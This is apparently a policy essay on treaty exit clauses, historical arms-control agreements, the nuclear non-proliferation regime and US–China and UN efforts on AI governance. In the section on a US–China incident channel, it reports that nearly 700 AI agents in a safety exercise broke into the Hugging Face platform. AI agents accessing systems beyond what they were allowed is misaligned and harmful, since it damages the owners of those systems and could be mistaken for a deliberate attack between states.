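The duty to give reasons restrains a government very little, since the departing state alone judges its own supreme interests. The United States and Russia dropped this duty in their Moscow Treaty of 2002. Its text, which Outlook India reprinted, lets either side leave on three months' written notice.

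The notice period matters more, and three months is short for a nuclear treaty. A state that already holds plutonium could make bomb parts within weeks of leaving. North Korea shortened the period further. It had suspended its first notice in 1993, a day before the notice was due to take effect, and in 2003 it claimed it needed to wait only one more day.

According to Helfer, Koremenos found longer notice periods in treaties whose members have reason to cheat. An AI treaty drafted for the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows this pattern. Its Article XV copies the "supreme interests" test but requires twelve months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to help inspectors certify that it could no longer build dangerous AI. A state that complied would still be under the treaty's main limit after leaving, so a great power might well see this as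 no right of exit.

Governments can also make exit harder through domestic law. Galbraith (2018) describes leaving a treaty as legally easy for American presidents but politically difficult when the agreement is important. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty and Donald Trump left the INF Treaty without a vote in Congress. In Moldova and several other countries, the legislature must approve every withdrawal. Under Deudney's correlative constitutionalism, rival powers could adopt matching rules of this kind.

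### The end of the ABM and INF treaties

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences. If each superpower knew its missiles would get through, it had less reason to build more. From 1974, each side could have only one defended area, with up to 100 interceptors. By 2001 the Bush administration wanted to protect the whole United States against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. It gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, which took effect six months later, as the Federation of American Scientists records.

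The treaty had a joint commission to consider amendments and changes in the strategic situation, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear security. But Washington and Moscow had failed to agree on an amendment that would permit a limited national defence.

The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seemed to do little harm at first. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) reports that Russia called the decision "a mistake" but did not claim to feel threatened. Russia then abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 Putin presented a gliding warhead and a nuclear-powered torpedo as a response to American missile defences. Russia might have built some of these weapons anyway, but a government that judged the withdrawal by its first year would have missed most of the possible harm.

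The INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, ended after an accusation of cheating. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2019) sets out the American case that Russia secretly developed a forbidden cruise missile from the mid-2000s and tested it well beyond 500 km. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. Inspectors could not settle the dispute because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as planned.

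The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) describes how the United States left the treaty. Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018 and gave formal notice on 2 February 2019. The United States and Russia both suspended their participation that day, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August. The United States could have revoked its notice during those six months, and offered to consider doing so if Russia returned to compliance. Less than three weeks after the treaty lapsed, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that flew more than 500 km.

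If the American accusation was correct, the exit clause gave the compliant party a remedy, but using it freed both sides from the limit. The treaty had also become less attractive to Washington because China had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned type.

### New START and the months since

Neither side withdrew from New START. The two governments used its only extension in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

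Inspections and most data exchanges had already stopped, so the expiry mainly removed the numerical limits. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát* reports that Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Russia says it received no answer. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

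The Russian diplomat Gennady Gatilov blamed the expiry on the United States wanting to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He probably meant stored warheads that the United States could load onto its existing missiles. Some American land-based missiles carry one warhead but have room for three. Russia has stored warheads too, so both countries have something like a recessed arsenal in addition to their deployed one, but without the mutual monitoring that Deudney wants.

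Neither government now has to admit inspectors or report where its missiles are. Under New START, Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that satellites could follow it (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). Satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, so each country would have difficulty confirming that the other had stayed below the old warhead limit.

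The Kremlin's spokesman expected any arms-control negotiations to be long and meticulous, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions.

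Each power also wants different countries in the negotiations. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 each. China wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts any limit. Russia wants to take British and French weapons into account, while France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. Equal limits would let China build up to the American level, while unequal limits would require China to accept a lower rank.

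### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy had very expensive plans for new battleships. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they scrapped many ships and stopped most battleship construction for ten years. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000 (60 percent of the American allowance), and France and Italy 175,000 each. In return for Japan's lower limit, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

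The treaty limited each cruiser, a ship smaller and faster than a battleship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers. The navies soon competed to build cruisers of exactly the maximum size, and a conference in 1927 failed to stop them. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those limits.

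Many Japanese officers saw the ratios as an insult as well as a danger. They had wanted Japan to have 70 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers, but it received about 60 percent. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, had supported the London treaty. A nationalist shot him in November 1930, and he died of the wound the next year.

The Washington treaty was to run until the end of 1936 and, after that, until two years after any member gave notice. One member's notice would end it for all five. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and demanded equal limits. When the others refused, it walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and the treaty lapsed at the end of that year. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

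Japan's two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty warned the other navies, and in 1937 the United States began building new battleships. The notice period also gave Japan time to design the *Yamato*. The treaty had held back battleship construction among powers without a hegemon for fourteen years, a better record than most arms agreements have. But its ratios preserved the naval ranking of 1922, which Japan accepted only while its leaders thought a naval race would be worse.

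### When states leave organisations

These treaties are too few to show how often states leave. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) records 488 exits from international organisations since 1914. About a fifth were suspensions, in which an organisation forced a member out. The 387 voluntary withdrawals up to 2022 average three or four a year across 534 organisations, and the rate has not risen recently.

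In their account, governments usually leave, or threaten to leave, to bargain for change. Governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats. In 2018, for example, Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, then withdrew the threat after obtaining lower costs for the United States. Such threats are most useful to states that the other members cannot easily do without, so an exit clause that treats all members equally can still favour the strongest.

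Governments are more likely to leave when their preferences have diverged from the other members' and when their power is declining. A rising state can wait for better terms. Japan fits the first condition well. It was a rising power, but it may also fit the second, because the United States had begun in 1934 to build up to its full treaty allowance and Japan could expect its relative position at sea to worsen.

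Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no general link between strict enforcement and withdrawal, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to add penalties to a limit. About half of the departing states later return. But their data cover only organisations with at least three members and a secretariat, which excludes the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START. Leaving an arms limit for five years could also do more harm than leaving UNESCO for five years, because the government could return with an arsenal.

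### The problem of changing the limits

When a treaty limits one technology, states may move to another, as they did in the cruiser race. A fixed limit on computation also loosens as training methods improve. Suppose an AI treaty sets such a limit, and the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, a developer could stay just below the limit and train a model that would have required 243 times as much computation when the limit was set.

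The treaty could instead lower the threshold by a formula, but its drafters would have to guess the rate of progress. If the formula cut the threshold to one-third each year and the correct figure was one-fifth, the threshold would be nearly 13 times too high after five years. If the correct figure was one-half, it would be more than 7 times too low and would ban many harmless systems. Correcting the threshold every two years would keep the error below a factor of three in either case.

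Whoever makes the corrections gains power over the members. A majority could set the threshold just above what its own developers need and well below what a rival needs. It could also refuse to tighten a limit that suits its own companies.

The International Whaling Commission shows how members may react when a majority changes the limits. The Commission sets catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but a member that objects in time is not bound by them. Many countries with no whaling industry joined in the years before 1982, when the Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Norway objected and went on hunting. Canada left in 1982 and Iceland in 1992, and Japan announced its departure in 2018 after years of failed negotiations. The right to object let Norway stay a member, but it also exempted from the ban one of the countries that most wanted to hunt whales.

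States have tried several ways to keep rules up to date.

| Remedy | Example | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset date | New START | Members accept it more easily because they can wait it out | Limits and inspections end together if talks fail |
| Periodic renegotiation | The Washington treaty planned a conference after eight years to consider technical developments | The old limit stays in force during the talks | The member that gains from the old limit can block change |
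| Technical annex | The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals | Members can update details without rewriting the treaty | They may disagree about what counts as a detail |

A sunset date gives the most leverage to whichever side would gain more from having no limit. If the old rule continues until the members agree on a new one, the side it favours has the leverage. For a dangerous technology, continuing the old rule is usually safer, but a cautious power may refuse to join without a sunset date. The members could at least keep inspections going after the limits expired. Many investment treaties similarly protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends, as Helfer notes.

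Technical annexes have worked well where members already agreed on the aim. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok nerve agents to its lists in 2019, the year after a Novichok attack in England. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, goes further. Its members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already under control by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the decision binds all members. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

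An AI agreement could combine a formula with a similar division of powers. The threshold might fall to one-third of its previous level each year unless a technical panel adjusted the figure, which it could do by at most a factor of two. That would be enough to correct the errors in the example. A larger change, or a limit on something other than computation, would require the consent of both the United States and China. The panel could still favour one side within its range. And if a new training method cut the computation needed to train a model a hundredfold in one year, the panel could not lower the threshold enough without both countries' agreement.

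## The nuclear non-proliferation regime and the powers behind it

Any member may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on three months' notice, but in more than fifty years only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although more than thirty have explored building them. People who believe states can limit a dangerous technology without a world government often cite this record, but it is a good example of order without a hegemon only if states held back for reasons that did not depend on American power.

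### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 to keep nuclear weapons and prohibits all other members from having them. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, which it has refused to do.

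| | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | May keep them, but may not hand them to anyone or help other states build them | May not build or acquire them |
| Inspection | None required | Safeguards on all their nuclear material |
| Civilian nuclear technology | May use it and should share it | May use it and receive help with it |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith, with no deadline | The same duty, but no weapons to give up |

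The five nuclear powers kept their arsenals with the consent of most of the world and could expect fewer new nuclear rivals. The other states received help with nuclear power and a promise of disarmament. They also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb, which for many was probably worth more. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* reports that many of these states still called the treaty unfair. Argentina described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed".

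The promise of disarmament had little effect at first. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 by the mid-1980s. The number fell after the Cold War, to an estimated 12,241 in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The United States and Russia own about 90 percent of them.

The treaty was to run for only 25 years, which gave the states without nuclear weapons their one source of leverage. They could have threatened to let it lapse if the five nuclear powers did not disarm. In 1995 they agreed to make it permanent in return for political promises, including support for a Middle East zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which has still not been created.

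### Mutual interest and institutions

One explanation for the treaty's record is that most states are better off if nobody in their region has the bomb. A government might want nuclear weapons if its neighbour had them, but prefer that neither country did. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* gives two further reasons, domestic politics and the information that members gain about one another. It also points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

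It is hard to know how much of this is due to the treaty, because states that want nuclear weapons may choose not to join. Suppose 90 of 100 states join and one of them builds a bomb, while four of the ten outsiders do. The rate would be about 1 percent among members and 40 percent among outsiders, but the treaty could have had no effect if the outsiders stayed out because they wanted weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan all stayed out and built bombs. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites 13 quantitative studies with varying results, and asks whether statistics can determine the treaty's effect.

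If mutual interest and inspection explain most of the non-proliferation record, a weaker American commitment should change little. States would keep their promises as long as inspectors could work and their neighbours kept theirs.

### Collusion between the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), accept that most states comply willingly, but argue that the superpowers had to coerce the few that wanted the bomb whatever others did. In their theory, the superpowers could do this only because so few states needed coercing.

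Suppose that restraining one unwilling state costs 10 units a year, and that a world with few nuclear powers is worth 40 units a year to each superpower. One superpower acting alone would restrain at most four states, and two sharing the cost could restrain eight, but even together they could not restrain thirty. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, note that the superpowers also had reason to act together because each feared the other would exploit its restraint. If Washington had kept the bomb from West Germany while Moscow armed East Germany, the United States would have weakened its own side.

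A few determined states matter because others react to them. Imagine that state A will build a bomb unless someone stops it, B will build one if A does, and C will build one if both A and B do. Stopping A keeps all three from arming. If nobody stops A, all three arm, although B and C would have preferred a region without nuclear weapons. The historian Hal Brands, writing in the same forum, stresses Coe and Vaynman's point that governments give up the bomb more readily when they expect the great powers to hold back their rivals.

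Scholars disagree about why the superpowers began to cooperate. Coe and Vaynman point to trouble with newly armed allies. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, and China quarrelled with the Soviet Union and tested its own bomb in 1964. Leopoldo Nuti, another historian in the forum, thinks these quarrels mattered less than the growth of the Soviet arsenal. Once Soviet missiles could hit American cities, Washington had more reason to avoid a war over Europe and less reason to share nuclear weapons with its allies. He adds that Moscow worried mainly about Germany. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, similarly argue that the treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping nuclear weapons from spreading further.

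If Coe and Vaynman are right, the regime should weaken when American commitment declines, because enforcement would become harder for the remaining enforcers. It should also weaken if the United States stays committed but Russia and China stop helping. Macdonald asked in 2017 whether China would want to share this work as the Soviet Union had. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* now describes both Russia and China as "spoilers" of sanctions they once supported. It also cites the view that the United States damaged their trust by leaving the 2015 agreement with Iran and the INF Treaty, and by bombing Iran.

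### American guarantees and pressure

A third account gives most of the credit to the United States. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that since 1945 the US government has gone to extraordinary lengths to prevent, slow or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons to friends as well as enemies. It has used treaties, alliances, sanctions and preventive military action. In his view, its main aims were to protect the country from nuclear attack and to keep its freedom of action abroad.

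An alliance with the United States can discourage a country from building nuclear weapons, because protection reduces its need for them and the threat of losing that protection makes building them riskier. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium, but gave up the purchase in 1976 under American pressure. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) lists West Germany, Sweden and Taiwan among the other countries that the United States persuaded or coerced into nuclear restraint.

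Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, says that research of this kind has done much to undermine the idea of a grand bargain between states with and without nuclear weapons. There is strong evidence that Washington tried hard to prevent proliferation, but Gavin's critics question how consistent it was. Brands quotes the American defence secretary Harold Brown as saying that the government still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Brands also wonders how much of West Germany's and South Korea's restraint came from American promises and how much from the American troops stationed there.

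If inhibition explains the record, American decline should matter a great deal. Anderson and colleagues think inhibition depends on American power, agreement between the two main parties and other countries' acceptance of American leadership, and that all three have weakened. On one common index of military resources, the American share of world power fell from above 20 percent in the 1960s to 13 percent in 2016, when China's was 23 percent. The Senate approved the first START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, with 93 votes in 1992, but New START received 71 in 2010.

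The United States has also lost much of its hold on the reactor market. It supplied only 4 of the 33 foreign-built reactors begun between 2000 and the early 2020s, while Russia and China supplied 19. This limits the terms it can obtain from buyers. In 2014 it wanted Vietnam to make a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium, but had to accept a non-binding statement, because Japan and Russia would sell reactors with fewer conditions.

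Anderson and colleagues expect the United States to have less influence over other countries' nuclear choices and to have to offer more for each non-proliferation success, but they do not predict a rush to build nuclear weapons. In their example, Washington promised South Korea closer nuclear consultation in April 2023, and Seoul in return repeated a promise it had already made.

### Testing the explanations in 2025 and 2026

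| Main cause of restraint | Effect of weaker American commitment | Effect of a quarrel among the great powers |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual interest and institutions | Small while inspections continue | Small while inspections continue |
| Great-power collusion | Enforcement costs the other powers more | Enforcement fails even if the United States still wants it |
| American inhibition | Allies reconsider the bomb and demand more for staying without it | States under American pressure find other protectors |

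American allies have begun to discuss nuclear weapons more openly. In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should explore capabilities related to nuclear weapons. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi e mette in discussione la* (2025), an Italian report sympathetic to nuclear disarmament, said that month that European members of NATO were debating whether to accept French nuclear protection or even develop their own weapons. A country that changed its guarantor from the United States to France could still keep its promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build a bomb, but a country that developed its own weapons could not.

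The debates fit Gavin's explanation best, since they began among the countries that rely most on American protection. But no ally has announced a weapons programme, and politicians may raise the possibility of one partly to obtain firmer American promises. American commitment has also weakened unevenly. The United States was still willing to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, while its allies doubted that it would defend them.

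The treaty's members meet about every five years to review how well it is working. They adopt a final document only if everyone agrees, and they last did so in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the 2015 failure to the United States, which blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone, and the 2022 failure to Russia, which objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

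The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks. Negotiators had removed the most contentious passages from the draft, including concern about North Korea's nuclear programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. One paragraph still stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping this sentence. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward, and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

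That may be too gloomy. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without a final document, and the treaty's obligations all remain in force after a failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional issue caused each deadlock from 2015 on, and argues that the conferences should not focus on such issues. However, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, finds that divisions remain over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The failures are also worse for states without nuclear weapons than for the five, because since 1995 the conferences have been one of the few places where weaker members could press the five for specific steps towards disarmament.

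The conference only weakly supports the collusion theory, because the immediate dispute in 2026 was between the United States and Iran. The divided Security Council is better evidence for it, since Russia and China have obstructed sanctions on Iran and North Korea. The strongest evidence for mutual interest is that no other member has followed North Korea out of the treaty, even after the attacks on Iran and three failed conferences. But a government needs years to decide on a bomb and build one, so it is too early to conclude that the regime can work without great-power support.

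These explanations are partly compatible. Most members probably never wanted a bomb enough to build one, and American protection held back several that might have. The superpowers' cooperation made it harder for the rest to find help. It is uncertain how many of the members that willingly go without a bomb would still do so if both the protection and the pressure disappeared.

### The ban treaty of 2017

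By the early 2010s, many governments without nuclear weapons had lost patience with the five recognised nuclear powers. Anderson and colleagues cite the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that Barack Obama's presidency had disappointed campaigners. They reasoned that if a president who spoke in favour of disarmament could not change much, they needed a method that did not depend on Washington.

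In July 2017, 122 countries voted at a United Nations conference for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, without waiting for the states that owned the weapons. The treaty took effect in January 2021. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* lists what it forbids, including developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Every member has the same duties, whether or not it had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Anderson and colleagues see the treaty as resistance to an American-led nuclear order that its supporters considered illegitimate.

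The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. They argued that the ban ignored the international security situation and was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. In 2018 all five nuclear-weapon states declared that the new treaty would not bind them and risked undermining the NPT. They preferred gradual disarmament that took account of security conditions. Supporters of the ban answer that it complements the NPT, and that deterrence depends on a continuing risk of nuclear war.

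The nuclear states have a serious argument that security conditions must improve before they disarm, since the ban would not make it safe for one of them to give up its weapons while its rivals kept theirs. But they have used these same conditions for decades to explain why they cannot yet keep their own promise to disarm, and they largely create those conditions themselves.

The ban had 75 parties at its first review conference in late 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. By Downs and his co-authors' measure, the ban is shallow for most of its members, since they had already promised under the NPT not to build a bomb, but it would be very deep for the nine states that refuse to join. Its supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons less respectable. They can point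 to some attention to past harm, such as France's recent expansion of compensation for victims of its tests, but not to any reduction in an arsenal.

### A limit sponsored by two powers

The NPT has some features of a constitutional limit. It covers a whole class of weapons and is very hard to change. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's board. But this difficulty protects the privileges of the five as firmly as it protects the limit. The treaty does not bind strong and weak states equally, because it lets the states with the most dangerous weapons keep them.

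The Non-Proliferation Treaty does restrain the superpowers in one respect. By promising not to hand over nuclear weapons, each gave up a way of strengthening its allies. The United States abandoned a plan for a jointly crewed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles, which Moscow feared would give West Germany a share in controlling the missiles. No higher authority forced either side to make this promise, so to that extent the treaty is an example of restraint between rivals without a hegemon.

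However, the superpowers gave up fairly little by making the promise, since both had come to see more nuclear-armed states as a danger to themselves. West Germany gave up much more, because it had the industry to build a bomb and faced a nuclear-armed enemy. Enforcement has also been selective. Kaplow (2015) writes that it is "nearly always at the discretion of the punishing state", so a violator's treatment depends partly on which states want to punish it.

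The regime's most successful years are also poor evidence that order can hold without a hegemon, because the United States was then far stronger than any other country and Russia usually cooperated with it. Between 1991 and 1996, South Africa joined the treaty after dismantling its bombs, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, and the members made the treaty permanent.

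The record therefore shows that two rivals can uphold a limit on other states when it suits them both, but it is much weaker evidence that great powers will accept comparable limits on themselves. Hatz reports that plans to control AI through a club of advanced states face the same criticism as the nuclear regime, that they would worsen inequality between countries. An American and Chinese pact to keep everyone else from building the most capable AI would resemble the NPT fairly closely, unless the two countries also agreed to stop building it themselves.

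## Agreements and proposals on artificial intelligence

By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to set up a way to warn each other about accidents. According to the United States, their presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. The two countries have not agreed to any limit on how capable AI systems may become, their own or anyone else's. The most complete draft treaty would stop the development of more capable systems everywhere, which two governments could do only if they controlled enough of the world's AI.

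### Who has power over AI

The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters, and China about 15 percent, by the estimates already mentioned. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guess that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These are rough figures from researchers who want a halt, but they suggest that neither country is a hegemon in AI and that even together they could not hold others back for long without enforcement.

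Other countries control parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. China supplies most of the world's gallium and germanium, which chipmakers also use. China had suspended a ban on exporting them to the United States, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. These suppliers could slow a rival's growth, but they cannot switch off chips they have already sold.

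Private companies build nearly all the leading AI systems, and governments influence them mainly through export rules, contracts and licences. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese organisations had been renting computing power abroad without buying the restricted chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

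Export controls may help the United States keep its lead for now, but they also give China a reason to make its own chips. Trump has acknowledged this, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If they catch up, inspectors enforcing a future treaty could no longer rely on a few foreign suppliers to keep track of new chips and would need access to Chinese factories.

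### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024 but announced no agreement. The current series of talks began in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed.

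ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese government statements, which are almost identical. The White House wrote that the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026". Both statements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

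*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The term is Trump's new name for AI in general, so it does not confine the talks to systems far beyond human ability. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, kept the usual name. This difference matters much less than the fact that neither text contains a limit on AI, a duty to report an incident, an inspection or a penalty.

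Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Two days after the summit, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave 27 November as the date of the next formal dialogue. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin, that the dialogue should next consider what developers must do before releasing a system. It remains unconfirmed whether the 27 November dialogue took place.

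Bessent also said that in Shenzhen the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within two seconds is "involved" in the decision, so the understanding could permit almost anything. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed in writing a narrower but clearer principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

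These understandings also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A constitutional limit has to work under other leaders too, and Trump has two years left in office.

### What the incident channel could do

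A warning channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents used OpenAI models and were taking part in a safety exercise, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If they had broken into a Chinese power company's network instead, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American attack.

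The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. A hotline message calling the break-in an accident would not be enough, since a government that had attacked on purpose would send the same message. To be convincing, the sender might have to trade some security for transparency by sharing records of what the agents did, which could reveal how its systems work or where its defences are weak.

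The two governments have not said which incidents would require a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that one trigger could be an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Agents that entered a Chinese database without permission but damaged nothing would require a warning under Triolo's criterion but not under Chan's.

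In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, calls for similarly precise rules on which AI incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen when a government fails to report.

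Triolo notes that such rules would also require each government to first make its own companies report serious incidents, because it cannot pass on a warning it never received. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither side has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A channel is also useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

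### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies to deal with non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They summarise research on AI's risks and benefits every year but do not prescribe policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and other groups. The Assembly scheduled its meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

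China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal emphasised shared development, help for poorer countries and coordination of national rules.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it asks of them | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Talks, and a way to send warnings | None announced |
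| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | A yearly report; states promise nothing | None; the panel cannot inspect models |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and other groups | Discussion | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed in 2025 | Any country that wishes to join | Cooperation on development, skills and rules | None proposed |

The scientific panel could be the most useful of these for a future treaty, because rivals would need to agree on which systems are dangerous. However, its members rely largely on published research and what developers choose to tell them.

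The United States opposes giving such bodies more authority. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. At the Shenzhen summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reports. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused majority decisions because it could count on only one other vote. The United States has a similar reason to be wary of AI bodies in which developing countries, whose support China has courted, hold most of the votes.

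China has more to gain from wide membership, but it also holds bilateral talks with the United States. Its position is therefore less inclusive than its proposal for a world organisation suggests.

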